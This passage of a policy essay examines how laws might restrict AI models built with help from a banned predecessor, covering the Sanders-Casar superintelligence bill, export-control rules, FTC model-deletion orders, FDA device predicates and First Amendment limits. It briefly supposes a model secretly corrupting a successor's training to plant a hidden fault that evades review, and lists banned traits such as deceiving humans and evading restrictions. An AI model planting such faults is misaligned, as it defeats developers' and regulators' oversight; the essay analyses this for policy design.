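A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would restrict models by what they can do. Sanders announced the plan on September 3, citing the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*), and the two released the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before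 releasing it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The part most relevant to successors would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The ban on deployment expressly covers internal use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first characteristic as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's ability to modify its own functions, getting around restrictions to hack into computers, deceiving humans, and helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

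If A had the first trait, its developer could not keep A, let alone use it to build B. Whether B was lawful would depend on its own traits, whatever A had contributed. The sponsors therefore don't need extended review to stop a fast development loop, because they would ban the models that drive it. But if A had corrupted B's training and left a hidden fault, and B showed none of the six traits, the list would not cover B, and its safety would depend on the new department's approval process.

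Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors' press release supports this, since it describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". It is debatable whether METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that automates part of the work might qualify either way. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

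*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the new department could also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. A developer might then be able to keep the model, though skill at AI research would be hard to remove. The definition of superintelligence includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so hiding an ability behind a classifier or with brief unlearning would probably not be enough.

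The bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress in September (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its sponsors without endorsing the ban and called for a more measured approach. In November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. Its drafters will have to define recursive self-improvement. The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would at least have the government measure the activity first.

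### Rules that follow a thing into its products

Regulators in other fields already restrict some products because of how companies made them. The comparisons with Model B here are inferences from how three such rules work, not proposals by the agencies that apply them.

**Export control.** Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can control goods made entirely abroad if they are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software. The regulations define a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology. They also cover goods from a factory if the factory, or a major part of it, is itself such a product. Whether the rule applies usually also depends on the destination or the buyer. In 2020, for example, the Commerce Department used a version of the rule to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools.

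The factory clause fits A's work on B better. If A wrote the training software and the graders, it built something like the factory that produced B. A rule covering only immediate products would reach a distilled model but might miss B. Both versions stop after a step or two, so a law can cover a technology's products without covering everything later made from them.

The rule would do little about B, though. An American company's model is already subject to export law because it is in the United States, and using it there isn't an export. The rule would matter more for a foreign company's model distilled from A. Officials would then have to prove where the training data came from, which a model's weights don't show. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule applied the direct product idea to certain model weights trained abroad, but it covered them because of the advanced chips used in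 training, which are easier to trace. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

**Deletion orders.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies destroy models built from data they should not have had. In 2021 Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, settled FTC charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. It had to delete any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. The next year WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that one of its apps had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete what they had made from its customers' images.

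These orders can cover a model if the company used the data in any way to build it, and the FTC does not have to show that the model is dangerous. But the orders require wrongdoing, because the FTC wants to stop a company from profiting from data it obtained unlawfully. An order normally binds only the company that broke the law.

The FTC's orders to destroy models would not fit B if A had done all its work on B before the block, when using A was lawful. They would fit well if the developer had secretly kept using A after a research ban. Making the developer discard B, or go back to a checkpoint from before the violation, would remove what it had gained. A fine might not, because finishing a frontier model early could be worth more than the fine. But the FTC got these orders mostly through settlements with companies that had much less to lose. A developer told to destroy a model that cost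 it billions of dollars would almost certainly go to court.

**Medical devices.** Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate, and usually doesn't have to prove from scratch that the new device is safe and effective. The new device can then serve as a predicate for later devices.

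If the FDA removes a device from the market, or a court finds the device adulterated or misbranded, later manufacturers can't use it as a predicate. But manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, and a voluntary recall doesn't disqualify a device. A recall also doesn't automatically reopen the clearance of devices that relied on the recalled one. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon got clearance for a surgical mesh by comparing it with Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling. Boston Scientific recalled the sling the following year, but Ethicon's mesh stayed on sale.

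Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined 156 devices cleared this way that had recalls of the most serious class between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same class. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely to have such a predicate as matched devices without a recall of that class. Among the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates themselves, and 50 of those had at least one descendant with a recall of that class.

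These figures are the best evidence from any of the three fields that trouble with one product predicts trouble with its descendants. They don't prove that the later devices inherited a fault, because some kinds of device, such as infusion pumps, are riskier than others, and matching can only partly correct for that.

Another difference is that A helps to build B, whereas a predicate helps the manufacturer get permission to sell the new device. The precedent therefore fits a successor that passed review by comparison with A, for example under the EU code's lighter route. If a regulator later blocked A, that successor's clearance would lose its basis, and the regulator should reopen it. If B had passed a full review of its own, blocking A would weaken that review only if A had supplied some of the tests.

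### Constitutional limits

In the United States, a developer would probably use the First Amendment's protection of free speech to challenge any rule that required approval before release. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning rules that forbid speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed licensing only if the censor had the burden of proof, any delay was brief and a court could rule promptly.

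Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court could decide. Other appeals courts have agreed that code can be speech but let governments regulate what the code does. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

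The developer's free speech claim is probably strongest if it wants to publish B's weights and a research paper explaining them, and weaker if it only wants to sell access to B. A rule against using A to write training code looks more like a limit on how a company runs its laboratory. Of the rules considered here, a research ban is therefore the least vulnerable to a free speech challenge, and a rule that held back publication of every model A had worked on is the most vulnerable. If a court did treat B as speech, it would ask how closely the restriction matched the danger. The restriction would be easier to defend if A had graded the training for the skill that led to the block than if A had only tidied the documentation.

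Under the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, an order restricting a developer could expire before a judge ruled on the facts. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that the section itself or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. A provisional order could lapse after 45 days with no final order, and the June block on Anthropic's models lasted only eighteen days. While a provisional order was in effect, the developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but the Secretary who issued the order would also make the decision.

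Disclosure rules raise a milder version of the same issue, because they compel a company to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated controversial content. Requiring a developer to log which models wrote B's training data is less open to this objection than requiring an opinion about B's risks, particularly if the developer sends the log to a regulator in confidence.

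Vague criminal laws can violate the right to due process. The Sanders and Casar bill sets penalties of up to 20 years in prison for reckless as well as deliberate violations, so engineers would need to know in advance when a model "greatly" accelerates research. A numerical limit, such as 8% of the development cycle, would give them more warning, although they could still be unsure whether a new model exceeded it.

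An agency would also need clear authority from Congress. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). The June order already depended on a new interpretation of export control, and extending it to models that Mythos 5 had helped build would have required another. An order based on explicit wording, like the FRONTIER Act's clause on derived models, would be much easier to defend.
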